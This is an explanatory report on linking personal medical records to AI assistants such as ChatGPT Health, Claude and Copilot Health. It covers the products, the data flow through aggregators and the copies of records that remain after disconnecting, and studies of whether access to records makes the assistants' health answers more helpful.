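# Giving AI assistants access to personal medical records: benefits, risks and safeguards

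## Medical records, AI assistants and why the two are being connected

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot or agent, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot, that people use for anything from recipes to tax questions, and many also ask it about their health. Until recently, its answers could draw only on what a person typed or uploaded. Since January 2026, several companies have let people link an assistant to their hospital and clinic records, so that an answer about tiredness, for example, can take account of last month's blood count and an old thyroid diagnosis. Once linked, these become a connected record, which synchronises with the provider's copy and which the assistant can read during a conversation.

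A medical record is the information a health provider keeps on a patient, including diagnoses, medicines, test results and clinicians' notes. A blood result is a number with a date and a normal range, so software can chart it easily. But a clinician's note is prose, often full of abbreviations, and may include the reasoning behind a prescription as well as what the patient said in confidence about drinking or a failing marriage.

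In the United States, no single institution keeps a patient's complete medical record. Each hospital group, family practice and laboratory records its own dealings with the patient, and a person who moves city or sees a specialist outside the group leaves another partial record behind. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) makes this its main argument for connecting records, saying that the context behind a health question is spread across several portals, apps and devices, and that few people ever see it together. HLTH's *HealthEx and Anthropic Partner to Bring Personal Health Records Directly to Claude* (2026) gives some idea of how many organisations hold records. It reports that HealthEx, an aggregator that collects a person's records from many providers and passes them to an app, draws on more than 50,000 provider organisations.

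### What an assistant adds to a patient portal

Most US patients can look at their records through a patient portal, a website or app where a provider shows patients the records it holds on them. Portals typically list results and notes as the provider filed them, and patients have to work out what they mean. Results often arrive before anyone has explained them. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, asked people who had used AI for health questions why they did so, and 28% said a major reason was that they had received test results before they could discuss them with a provider.

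An assistant can answer a question asked in ordinary words using several providers' records at once. OpenAI's examples are comparing a new result with earlier tests, putting a visit note into plain language, summarising what has changed since the last appointment, and drawing up questions for the next. Since late September, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a user can also select a lab result and get an explanation without typing anything. Some uses are barely medical, such as suggesting restaurants that suit a user's food allergy.

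Developers also hope that AI assistants will flag what a busy clinician has missed. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) recounts a story that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of applications, told at a press preview. Simo was in hospital with a kidney stone in 2025 when she developed an infection, and a resident (a doctor in training) prescribed a standard antibiotic. Simo checked the drug against her medical history in ChatGPT, which flagged that it could reactivate a life-threatening infection she had had years before. According to Simo, the resident was relieved, and explained that she had only a few minutes per patient on rounds and that the records were not organised to make such a risk easy to see.

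This is one story, told by an executive presenting the product, and it doesn't show how often assistants give similar warnings that turn out to be wrong. It does show the appeal, because the decisive fact was years old and Simo had no one with the time to check the new prescription against it. ChatGPT Health did not exist until the following January, so Simo was doing by hand what that feature automates.

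How much an assistant can do with a medical record depends partly on its context window, the text a language model can read when it writes an answer. This includes the user's question, earlier messages in the chat and any passages the software has fetched from elsewhere. A diagnosis in a synchronised record can affect the answer only if it is in the context window. Products need not load the whole record. According to HLTH, Claude retrieves only a specific portion of the record that HealthEx has gathered.

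Memory is a store of facts that an assistant keeps from past conversations and reuses in later ones. If someone mentions an early work schedule while asking about sleep, the assistant may take it into account in a different chat weeks later. A plugin lets an assistant read from or act in another service, such as email or a calendar. According to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT uses a read-only plugin for connected health data, so it cannot edit a provider's record or write anything to Apple Health. Other plugins can send information out. In OpenAI's example, a user asks ChatGPT to send a running partner a training plan based on Apple Health data.

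### The products and their dates

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space inside ChatGPT where users could connect medical records and wellness apps. A small group of early users got access first, and others could join a waitlist (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). OpenAI excluded users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Users could connect medical records only in the US, through an aggregator called b.well.

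Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features* that Anthropic followed on 11 January with a partnership that let people ask Claude about their own records through HealthEx. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pushes into healthcare to help patients understand their medical records* (2026), US subscribers to the paid Pro and Max plans could use the feature straight away, with no waitlist, and could add data from fitness apps.

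On 12 March, Microsoft opened a waitlist for English-speaking US adults to use Copilot Health, a part of Copilot that it keeps isolated from the rest. *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026) describes a product that would combine records from HealthEx with readings from more than 50 wearable devices and lab results from Function, which sells its members regular tests. The announcement presents this work as a step towards "medical superintelligence", meaning AI with the breadth of a general physician and the depth of a specialist, but ends with a notice that the product is not for diagnosing or treating disease. A reader could fairly take the notice as a description of the product in March and "medical superintelligence" as Microsoft's goal for it.

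The largest expansion came on 23 July, when OpenAI began rolling out its health feature, now called Health in ChatGPT, to logged-in US adults on the web and Apple's mobile devices, including those with free accounts. Users could connect Apple Health, One Medical clinics, Function and supported hospital systems. These include hospitals that use record software from Epic or Oracle Health, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. OpenAI also stopped confining connected data to the separate health space, so with the user's permission, ChatGPT can now use it in any chat.

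In August, Function launched a connector that sends its members' data to several AI assistants, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft had gathered data from many providers into one assistant. *Function Launches Health Data Connector for ChatGPT, Claude, and Perplexity* (Pennic, 2026) reports that members can bring results from more than 160 lab tests, with clinicians' notes, into ChatGPT, Claude or the AI search service Perplexity. Users' choice of laboratory therefore no longer determines which assistant they can use, but copies of the same results can end up with more than one AI company.

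ChatGPT Health did not reach Android until November. OpenAI announced new versions at the start of the month, but on the 17th Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026) still gave no release date for them. A week later, Schwartz (2026) reported the launch in *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android*, traces it to OpenAI's release notes of 19 November, which also announced the feature for the desktop app and for dots, OpenAI's always-on agents that keep working on a task between conversations. The feature remained available only to adults in the US.

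By late March, Healthcare Dive listed Amazon among the companies that had rolled out chatbots for health questions. Google had announced a partnership with b.well in October 2025 but had not yet unveiled a set of health features for its Gemini chatbot when Microsoft launched Copilot Health, according to *Microsoft launches Copilot Health, a dedicated space for personal health data* (Nolan, 2026). Apple is a data source for these launches, since ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot can all draw on Apple Health.

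### How many people ask, and how many upload

In January OpenAI said that more than 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health or wellness each week, based on an analysis of de-identified conversations. By July its figure was more than 300 million. Gross and colleagues report that Microsoft's consumer products answer over 50 million health questions a day, which is not comparable with OpenAI's figure because it measures questions rather than people. All of these figures come from the companies themselves, and none measures how many people have connected a medical record.

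Microsoft has also published a study of more than 500,000 Copilot conversations from January 2026. According to Nolan's summary, nearly one in five involved someone's symptoms or a condition. Personal health questions rose sharply in the evening and overnight, when most clinics are shut, and one in seven of them concerned somebody other than the user, such as a child, parent or partner. Connected records describe one patient, so they are poorly suited to questions about other people. OpenAI intends the connection for the user's own records and advises anyone looking into another person's health to use a separate account or project.

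The best independent figures come from KFF, which surveyed 1,343 US adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026. It found that 32% had used an AI tool for information or advice on physical or mental health in the past year, well below the 80% who had asked a health professional and the 68% who had used a search engine. Of the AI users, 41% had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. These uploaders make up 13% of all adults and 19% of those under 30. The margin of error is 3 percentage points for the whole sample but 6 for the AI users, so the true share of uploaders among AI users could plausibly be 35% to 47%. Because the survey predates the July release and covered uploading, it is better evidence of how willing people are to give a chatbot medical information than of how many have connected a record.

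In KFF's survey, 65% of the uploaders were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, though only a quarter were very concerned. Among all adults, 77% had some concern. Some people who worry about disclosure are evidently uploading anyway, and their reasons for using AI suggest why. Most wanted a quick answer, but 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Among users under 30, that last figure was 38%.

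Someone who cannot get an appointment may have no medical care for these products to support, although the companies say their products support care and do not replace it. KFF found that 58% of those who asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Some of the rest will have had questions too minor to need one, but the survey does not separate them from people who needed a doctor and went without.

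Regular use of chatbots for health information and advice appears to be growing. An earlier KFF poll found that 17% of adults used them this way at least once a month. In a 2026 poll, covered in Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*, the share was 29%.

### Who takes which side

Developers say that medical records give an assistant useful context. Simo told reporters that ChatGPT "can put every question in the context of your entire medical history", and Gross and colleagues argue that most people need help understanding the health information they already have more than they need additional information. In Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate*, Andrew Crawford, senior counsel at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, points out that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, binds providers and insurers but generally not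 consumer apps. Each AI company therefore sets its own rules for the data it receives, and Crawford thinks weak rules could put sensitive information in real danger. Other critics distrust the chatbot itself. Aidan Moher asked on Bluesky what would happen when a model trained to encourage its users' biases met "a hypochondriac with a headache". Anil Dash, an advocate for more humane technology, also thought it unwise to give a chatbot medical information, but granted that its answers are easier to follow than medical jargon and easier to get than the care most people can afford. Bobby Mukkamala, president of the American Medical Association, welcomes patients who have used AI for research and arrive with better questions, but in PBS's *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* he calls AI "an assistant but not an expert" and wants physicians to stay involved. OpenAI and Microsoft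 both state that their health products are not for diagnosis.

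## How a medical record reaches an assistant and where copies remain

A patient who connects a medical record to an assistant will recognise the hospital and the AI company, but may not know about the aggregator between them, or the national network that sometimes passes requests between health systems. The patient's choices along the way and the contracts between these companies determine how many copies remain and who can delete them.

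### Choosing a provider and proving identity

To connect a record to ChatGPT, a user opens the Health tab, searches for a provider by name, signs in to that provider's patient portal and agrees to share the data. OpenAI says ChatGPT may also suggest a connection during a conversation, for instance when someone who hasn't linked their One Medical account asks about a recent visit there.

The hospital uses the portal login to identify which record to release and to check that the person asking is the patient. But the user has to sign in separately for every provider. The blogger evestel spent several days in January trying Claude's new connectors and ran into forgotten passwords and outdated hospital systems (*Claude Healthcare quick impressions*).

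Alternatively, users can prove their identity once and let the aggregator search for their records. HealthEx (2026) asks users for a government ID and a biometric check. At b.well, people pass a similar identity check and then search the company's network without entering any portal passwords, according to *b.well*, a page from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. The check meets IAL2, the middle of three levels in US federal guidelines, which requires evidence that an identity document is genuine and belongs to the person presenting it. Fierce Healthcare's *Microsoft unveils Copilot Health as an AI health companion for consumers* reports that Copilot users can take either route.

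An identity check spares the patient from entering passwords but involves another company, the identity provider. That company sends b.well a credential with the patient's verified details, and b.well has to send some of those details to each network it searches. The identity provider learns who the patient is but doesn't need to see any test results.

### FHIR, tokens and the national network

An aggregator that connects through a portal login receives the record in FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the standard format US providers use to release records to apps. FHIR divides a record into small items of fixed types, such as laboratory results and diagnoses. Each laboratory result has labelled fields for the test name, value, unit and date, so software can line up five years of cholesterol results from different laboratories without interpreting prose. A clinician's note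 also has a FHIR type, but its text is usually sent as an attached document, which the assistant still has to read.

The patient logs in on the hospital's page, so under the usual FHIR procedure neither the aggregator nor the AI company sees the password. Once the patient agrees to share the data, the hospital's server issues a token, a string of characters that the aggregator sends with every later request. The token gives access to the kinds of data the patient approved, in that patient's record only, until it expires or the hospital cancels it. b.well's *Privacy and Security Statement* (2026) lists tokens among the information the company holds. While a token is valid, the aggregator can collect new results without another login. When access expires, a ChatGPT user has to select "Reconnect" and follow the prompts.

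The national network is the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement, or TEFCA. The US health department's leaflet *TEFCA and You* (2024) describes it as a way for patients and doctors to reach information now held in many separate record systems. Hospitals join through large networks that have agreed to common rules. TEFCA has no central database, so a request passes from one network to another until it reaches a hospital that holds the patient's record.

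Patients have their own route through TEFCA, known as individual access services. A company that has checked a patient's identity requests the records on the patient's behalf. Fierce Healthcare reports that HealthEx developed its version with partners including the identity company CLEAR, so that patients would not have to log in to several portals. HealthEx says its requests travel through another company's network, MedAllies, which connects it to providers that use Epic's software. b.well can also request a patient's records through TEFCA, but its terms rule out using the network to send records to other participants.

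The TEFCA route so far reaches fewer organisations than direct connections. The Next Web's *Microsoft launches Copilot Health* (2026) reports that HealthEx can reach more than 52,000 organisations through direct FHIR connections and more than 12,000 through TEFCA's individual access services. This is probably why HealthEx still asks Claude users for portal logins after checking their government ID.

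### b.well and HealthEx compared

b.well, the aggregator that supplies ChatGPT, appears to draw on more kinds of source than HealthEx, which supplies Copilot and Claude. Paubox (2026), a company that sells secure email to health providers, lists b.well's sources as providers' FHIR interfaces, TEFCA, regional exchanges, Medicare claims, the Department of Veterans Affairs, and pharmacy and laboratory networks. Qureshi, b.well's chief technology officer, says in *Connecting Your Health Records Into ChatGPT* that it reaches more than 2.2 million US healthcare providers and over 300 health plans. The provider figure presumably counts individual clinicians, many of whom work for the same hospital group, so comparing it with HealthEx's 52,000 organisations doesn't show which company would find more of a given patient's history.

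The bigger difference is who keeps the record between questions. b.well fetches it and passes it to OpenAI, which keeps a synchronised copy. HealthEx assembles a single record from all the patient's providers, and the assistant consults it when needed to answer a question. Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* accordingly says that Copilot Health doesn't store connected records and reads them only during conversations and when preparing "insights", the personalised cards on a user's home page. This keeps the full record out of Microsoft's storage, but a new copy still exists outside the hospital, apparently at HealthEx.

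HealthEx can share the same record with several companies. CMS's *HealthEx* lists Copilot and the wearable maker WHOOP as partners, and says a patient's existing connection can extend to new partners as they join. HIT Consultant reports that HealthEx now also supplies records to Meta's assistant, Muse, and that HealthEx's browser-based "Wallet" shows users every active connection and lets them end an AI company's access.

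Neither aggregator clearly states how long it keeps the records it collects for these assistants. Under b.well's *Smart Connect™ Terms of Use & Privacy and Security Notice* (2026), the company keeps retrieved records only until they are available in the user's chosen app or the user withdraws consent, except in audit logs and backups. Those terms cover the search by digital identity, but OpenAI's instructions for ChatGPT describe signing in to each provider. When users connect that way, b.well acts as a contractor under its customer's privacy notice, and b.well's statement sets no retention period. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) allows contractors to store personal data as part of their work for OpenAI and also sets no time limit.

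b.well does publish firm periods for its own-brand app, in b.well's *Privacy Policy* (2025). It deletes personal data 30 days after a user closes an account and after ten years if an account lies dormant. That policy excludes people who reach b.well through another company's product, so ChatGPT users can't rely on it. HealthEx's launch announcement for Claude gives no retention period at all.

### From the stored record to the answer

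After a user connects a provider to ChatGPT, the first synchronisation takes a few minutes, or longer for a large history. ChatGPT then prompts the user to check the conditions, medicines and family history it has found. Later synchronisations bring in new records, and ChatGPT can send the user an update about them without being asked.

When the user asks a question, the software must choose which parts of the record to put in the context window. Anthropic and HealthEx have explained this step in the most detail. Claude reaches the record through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic developed for connecting AI models to outside data sources. Anthropic's *HealthEx* lists nine tools that Claude can call, including separate ones for laboratory results, medicines, allergies and vital signs, and one that searches the health data. For a question about cholesterol, Claude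 might call the laboratory tool and then the medicines tool to see whether the patient takes a statin, but it would have no reason to fetch vaccinations. According to Kahn, Claude can also ask whether to look further back when it is unclear which information is relevant.

Users can limit the categories of data Claude may see, such as clinical notes. HealthEx decides which tools its connector offers, and Anthropic warns that it doesn't control the tools developers offer through connectors and can't verify that those tools will stay the same. OpenAI gives less detail about how ChatGPT selects data. It says ChatGPT may use connected data when it is relevant and the user allows it, and that adding "@Health" to a message makes this more likely.

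The context window is temporary working space, so the model does not retain the passages it read once it has finished an answer. But the saved conversation includes the answer and any results, dates or diagnoses it mentions.

### One cholesterol result, followed to the end

Suppose Ruth has a blood test at her family practice, and the laboratory measures her LDL cholesterol at 162 mg/dL. The laboratory keeps a record and sends the result to the practice, which shows it in the patient portal. Two organisations now hold the result, not counting the companies that host their software.

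Ruth then connects the practice to ChatGPT by signing in to the portal. The practice's server issues a token, b.well uses it to request her records, and OpenAI receives a synchronised copy. She asks whether her cholesterol has risen since last year. ChatGPT finds both years' results and replies that her LDL has risen from 141 to 162. Ruth says she wants to bring it down before her next appointment, and ChatGPT may store that goal for later chats because she has memory switched on. A few weeks later, she disconnects the practice.

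| Who holds the result | What they hold after the answer | What happens when Ruth disconnects |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | The original result | Nothing changes |
| Family practice | The result in its record system and portal | Nothing changes |
| b.well | A token, and the result at least while passing it on | No published deletion period for ChatGPT users |
| OpenAI: synchronised data | The result, with the rest of the connected record | OpenAI deletes it within 30 days |
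| OpenAI: saved conversation | Both LDL figures, as quoted in the answer | It stays until Ruth deletes the conversation |
| OpenAI: memory | Possibly her goal of lowering her cholesterol | It stays unless Ruth deletes it |
| Contractors of OpenAI and b.well | Whatever their work requires, such as hosted data | It depends on their contracts |

Four named organisations now hold the result, up from two, and OpenAI may hold it in three forms. Each additional copy is another place where a breach could happen.

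If Ruth used Copilot, HealthEx would replace b.well and hold her result in its assembled record. Microsoft would have no synchronised copy, but by default it stores health conversations for 18 months, including any figures quoted in them. With Claude, HealthEx would again hold the assembled record. The company says that connected data doesn't enter Claude's memory, but any figure Claude has already quoted in a saved chat would remain there.

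Evestel describes the connector that HealthEx supplies to Claude as "powered by Fasten Health", which would add another company to the list. HealthEx's announcement doesn't mention Fasten, so the only evidence for this is one user's account.

### What disconnecting removes

If Ruth disconnects her medical records, new results stop arriving and OpenAI's 30-day deletion period starts, but her LDL figures stay in her chat history. A user who has discussed an illness in dozens of chats would have to find and delete each one, or request deletion through OpenAI's privacy portal, which also covers data used in the health feature.

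Microsoft's rule is similar. When a user disconnects a source, Copilot loses access to it but keeps what the user discussed in past conversations. A single control, "Delete my health data", removes the conversations, the connections and the user's Health Profile, a short set of facts the user has asked Copilot to save.

Ending an assistant's access may also leave a copy of the record with the aggregator. b.well promises to act on a withdrawal of consent at once, but says this doesn't undo requests and disclosures the user had already authorised. HealthEx and its partners say users can revoke access at any time, which stops the assistant from reading the record. Their announcements for Claude don't promise that HealthEx will then delete the record it assembled, so a user who wants it deleted should ask HealthEx separately.

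None of these controls can retrieve information that has already been shared or used to train a model. If ChatGPT has sent a running partner a training plan based on Ruth's health data, the partner still has it. Until November, according to an earlier OpenAI help page, the company did not train its models on conversations that used connected records, whatever the user's settings. Under its notice of 19 November, OpenAI still excludes the synchronised data from training but may use conversations that refer to it, depending on the user's settings. Deleting a conversation would not reverse training that had already used it.

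### What fails to arrive

Neither aggregator reaches every provider. Microsoft acknowledges gaps in HealthEx's network, and OpenAI invites users who can't find their provider to contact its support team. A source open to doctors may also be closed to patients' apps. Paubox lists regional exchanges among b.well's channels, but NC HIEA's *Your Choices* explains that North Carolina's state exchange cannot give individuals copies of their records or release them to an unconnected health app acting for the individual. Patients there have to go to each provider for copies.

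Even a successful connection may transfer only part of a record. b.well warns that some sources share nothing through its connections, while others withhold kinds of information they consider especially sensitive. If a hospital withholds psychiatric notes, for example, the assistant may have no sign that they exist. Qureshi lists clinical notes, discharge summaries and imaging reports with clinicians' interpretations among the data ChatGPT can access, but not the scans themselves. HealthEx users can also choose to leave out whole health systems or individual visits.

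Records also go out of date. b.well mentions delays in transmission, and an expired token can leave an assistant with a history that stops months ago. Medicine lists are especially prone to this, because a hospital may go on listing a drug that the patient has stopped taking or that another doctor has replaced. A ChatGPT user can mark a medicine as no longer current, but this changes only their ChatGPT profile, not the hospital's list. If they later connect a different assistant, it will receive the old entry. b.well says a patient may have to go back to the organisation that supplied the data to have it corrected.

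Data from watches and fitness apps reaches ChatGPT separately, through Apple Health on an iPhone or Health Connect on an Android phone. ChatGPT receives only what the maker's app passes to those services, and some makers don't pass on their own scores. If someone asks why their Oura sleep score fell last week, ChatGPT may therefore base its answer on hours slept and heart rate, without having the score.

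## How much access to records improves the answers

Patients often don't know which facts about themselves matter medically, so they leave some out. Someone who asks about dizziness may not think to mention that they take blood pressure tablets, and without that fact an assistant can only give general advice. If the assistant could read the patient's medical record, the patient wouldn't have to guess what to mention. Researchers have tested whether people leave out important facts and whether answers improve when a record supplies them.

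### What people leave out when they describe symptoms

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Each participant played the patient in one or two scenarios, named conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose a course of action on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups consulted a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant internet search or their own knowledge.

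When the researchers gave the models the whole scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

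This gap of 60 percentage points overstates the benefit a connected record could bring, because more than half of it arose after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, which it did in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. On average, the rate of naming a relevant condition fell by about 26 points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by about 34 more between the conversation and the participant's final answer. Participants were poor at telling which of the chatbot's suggestions to believe, and a medical record doesn't solve that problem. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only a third were correct.

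Access to records may not do much about the first 26 points either. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned further symptoms later. But medical records don't include symptoms that began this evening. The student at the cinema has no long-term conditions and no family history of any, so his record would have added little. Although the trial is good evidence that people leave out necessary information, it is weak evidence that their records contain it.

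### Newer models, and assistants that ask questions

Participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024, and today's models are much stronger. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended the right level of care for respiratory problems, or an acceptable alternative, in 88.7% of its responses, compared with 82.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 75.3% for Grok 4.1. But these models were tested without human users, and Bean and colleagues had found that results from exam questions and simulated patients didn't predict how real people would fare. In *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, an article on the website of the vaccine alliance Gavi, a family doctor who worked on the trial says that studies of newer versions for triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care)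 suggest the same problems remain. Neither source repeats the trial with current models and members of the public.

A larger experiment with real patients suggests that an assistant can get many of the missing facts by asking for them. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to five versions of a symptom-checking assistant built on Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked for more information, using either the standard questions doctors learn for taking a history or questions the model chose. The researchers checked whether the assistant's five most likely diagnoses included the one participants reported getting from a health provider. The four versions that asked for more information were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let users lead. Accuracy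 did not differ significantly between the standard questions and the model's own.

A fair test would therefore compare an assistant that has the patient's record with one that has no record but asks good questions. An assistant can learn about today's symptoms only by asking. A record is more useful for facts that patients have forgotten, never understood or don't connect with the problem. Breda and colleagues measured the assistant's list of diagnoses but not what users remembered of it, so their result doesn't show whether interviewing would also help people act on a correct suggestion.

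### How Google tested answers with and without a record

The most direct evidence comes from *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (Sayres, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Google Research study. The researchers asked Gemini 3.0 Flash each of 2,257 health questions three times: with no record, with a short summary and with the full record. They matched the questions to 1,945 de-identified records from nine US health systems. The summary averaged 269 words and gave the patient's age, sex, conditions and medicines, plus race where the notes recorded it. The full record contained all the clinicians' notes in date order and averaged 12,921 words, although half of the records had about 6,000 words or fewer.

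The questions came from three sources:

- **Web searches (885).** These averaged seven words. A language model judged whether each could plausibly have come from a given patient, and the researchers kept only the good matches. "Is snoring unhealthy?" went with the record of a 55-year-old man who had sleep apnoea and a pacemaker.
- **Chatbot templates (516).** The researchers took common patterns from the Gemini app, such as asking whether a medicine is safe with a condition, and had a model fill in the details from the record.
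- **Patient calls (856).** These were questions that real patients had asked their care team by phone, which a model extracted from nurses' notes. The researchers cut off each record at the date of the call, so that Gemini couldn't read what happened next.

Clinicians rated the answers to 95 questions. Automated raters, language models following a written marking scheme, rated the answers to all 2,257 questions. Both used a five-step helpfulness scale, which the researchers converted to numbers, including −1 for "not at all helpful", 0 for "moderately helpful", 0.5 for "very helpful" and 1 for "extremely helpful".

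| Raters and questions | No record | Short summary | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, all 95 questions | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Clinicians, 22 web searches | −0.09 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Clinicians, 27 chatbot templates | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Clinicians, 46 patient calls | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Automated raters, same 95 questions | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Automated raters, all 2,257 questions | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

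By the clinicians' ratings, a short summary raised the typical answer from slightly better than moderately helpful to very helpful. The improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001) and appeared for all three kinds of question. The automated raters also gave higher scores to answers that used a record, but they scored those answers 0.3 to 0.5 higher than clinicians did. Their scores for all 2,257 questions are therefore better evidence that records help than of how much they help.

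### Short summary against full record

The clinicians saw no benefit from the other 12,000 or so words. The full record scored slightly lower than the summary, a difference that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.76). On the same 95 questions, the automated raters slightly preferred the full record. The p value for that comparison is 0.039 in one of the paper's tables and 0.077 in another, presumably because the two tables correct for different numbers of comparisons. Only the first is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Across all 2,257 questions, the automated raters' preference was statistically clear but tiny. By their scores, the short summary achieved about 96% of the full record's gain in helpfulness with roughly a fiftieth of the words.

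One likely reason is that the most important facts in many records are diagnoses and medicines, which the summary already lists. The full record also gave Gemini more chances to make mistakes, and automated raters found more date errors in the answers that used it. Clinicians criticised those answers in more detail because Gemini had attempted more ambitious medical reasoning. The 95 questions may have been too few to reveal a modest advantage for either version.

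The result is also better evidence of how much an assistant needs to read than of how much a patient needs to connect. A model wrote each summary from the complete notes, so the summaries didn't depend on the patient's memory. Sayres and colleagues meant them to represent what a person could fairly easily tell a chatbot, but some of the patients had eight or more long-term conditions, and someone typing from memory might well forget one. A summary that a patient writes unaided could be less useful than the ones in the study, although this matters less if an assistant can write the summary and the patient can check it.

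### A fast heartbeat, with and without the record

One of the study's worked examples is the question "What is the clinical significance of tachycardia?" Tachycardia is an abnormally fast heartbeat. The matched record belonged to a 16-year-old girl with a persistently fast pulse, weight loss and chronic fatigue.

Without the girl's record, Gemini defined tachycardia as a resting heart rate above 100 beats per minute and explained why it can strain the heart. It listed possible causes, from dehydration and caffeine to thyroid disease, and suggested reviewing her medicines and recent lab results. The clinician rated the answer "slightly helpful" because it didn't relate the condition to her own history, though it was reasonable and might have satisfied a healthy adult who had just learned the word.

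With the full record, Gemini first noted her pulse of 105 at a recent visit and reported that her doctor had seen a consistent pattern. It suggested that the fast pulse might be a clue to her weight loss and tiredness. It explained that the doctor's tests included one for an overactive thyroid and another for anaemia. It described her heart tracing as partly reassuring because the heart's natural pacemaker was working normally, only faster. It ended with the doctor's plan to check her again in three months and perhaps refer her to a heart specialist. The clinician rated this answer "extremely helpful".

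Here Gemini explained the doctor's thinking to the patient, which is valuable to someone who left the appointment confused. It didn't find anything her doctor had missed, so this case differs from Fidji Simo's story, which involved a missed drug risk. Much of the detail, including the ordered tests and the follow-up plan, came from the notes and would not have been in a list of conditions and medicines.

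In other examples, the short summary was enough. A woman who asked how to stop feeling dizzy was 13 weeks pregnant, with a diagnosis of threatened miscarriage. The answer without a record listed standard warning signs but not bleeding. With the summary, Gemini told her to contact her obstetrician or go to the emergency room if the dizziness came with a sudden increase in bleeding.

Another patient called to ask about alternatives to Keppra, an epilepsy drug, because she was drowsy and wanted a glass of wine a couple of times a week. She didn't mention that she was also taking Xanax and Suboxone, which both cause drowsiness. Without a record, Gemini discussed other epilepsy drugs and the effects of alcohol. With the summary, it said that the combination of drugs might explain her drowsiness, and warned that Xanax and Suboxone together can dangerously slow breathing. This is the study's clearest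 case of a patient leaving out a fact she may not have realised was important, and a list of her medicines was enough to supply it.

### What the scores leave open

More helpful answers are not necessarily safer or more accurate. Clinicians gave a mean score of 0.92 for agreement with medical consensus when Gemini had no record, 0.94 when it had the summary and 0.91 when it had the full record. Their overall harm score, on which higher means safer, was 0.72 with no record, 0.87 with the summary and 0.82 with the full record. Sayres and colleagues report no statistically significant gain in safety or accuracy from these ratings. However, their tables show that clinicians thought answers based on the full record were significantly less likely to cause harm than those without a record (p = 0.034). The automated ratings showed small but significant gains in both safety and accuracy. A real improvement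 in safety is plausible, but 95 questions were too few to establish it when scores were already high without a record.

The design also favoured answers that used a record. Every rater could see the patient's full record, even when judging answers that Gemini had written without it. This is reasonable for finding out what would have helped that particular patient, but it lowers the score of general advice that many people would be happy with. The marking scheme also required a low score for any answer that was "safe but entirely generic". For the automated raters, it also defined an actionable answer as one tailored to the patient's record. Predictably, their score for actionability rose from 0.15 without a record to 0.98 with a summary. Clinicians scored the answers without a record much higher on this measure, at 0.61, and their score rose to 0.85.

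The conditions also differed in their instructions, but this mattered less. With a record, Gemini received detailed instructions on how to answer like a good clinician, whereas without one it received only the question. When the researchers added similar instructions to the questions without a record, the automated helpfulness score rose from 0.18 to 0.26, compared with 0.93 for the summary, so better instructions explain only about a tenth of the gain.

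The users were simulated, and Gemini answered each question once and couldn't ask for missing facts, so the study can't show how much a record adds when an assistant interviews its users as well as SymptomAI did. The questions were also relevant to the records by design, so the results don't apply to questions that are unrelated to the user's medical history or concern another person. The patients were older than the US average and had eight long-term conditions on average, so their records had more to add than a healthy 25-year-old's would. All the authors worked at Google, which makes Gemini and has a partnership with b.well, so it would be especially valuable for an independent group to replicate the study.

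### Test results and wearable data

An independent test of ChatGPT Health suggests that lab results and other clinical findings can improve its advice on how urgently a patient needs care. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 patient scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as lab values, vital signs and physical exam results. They varied details such as the patient's race and sex to obtain 960 responses. ChatGPT Health chose the right level of urgency in 77.9% of responses with the added findings, compared with 54.6% without them.

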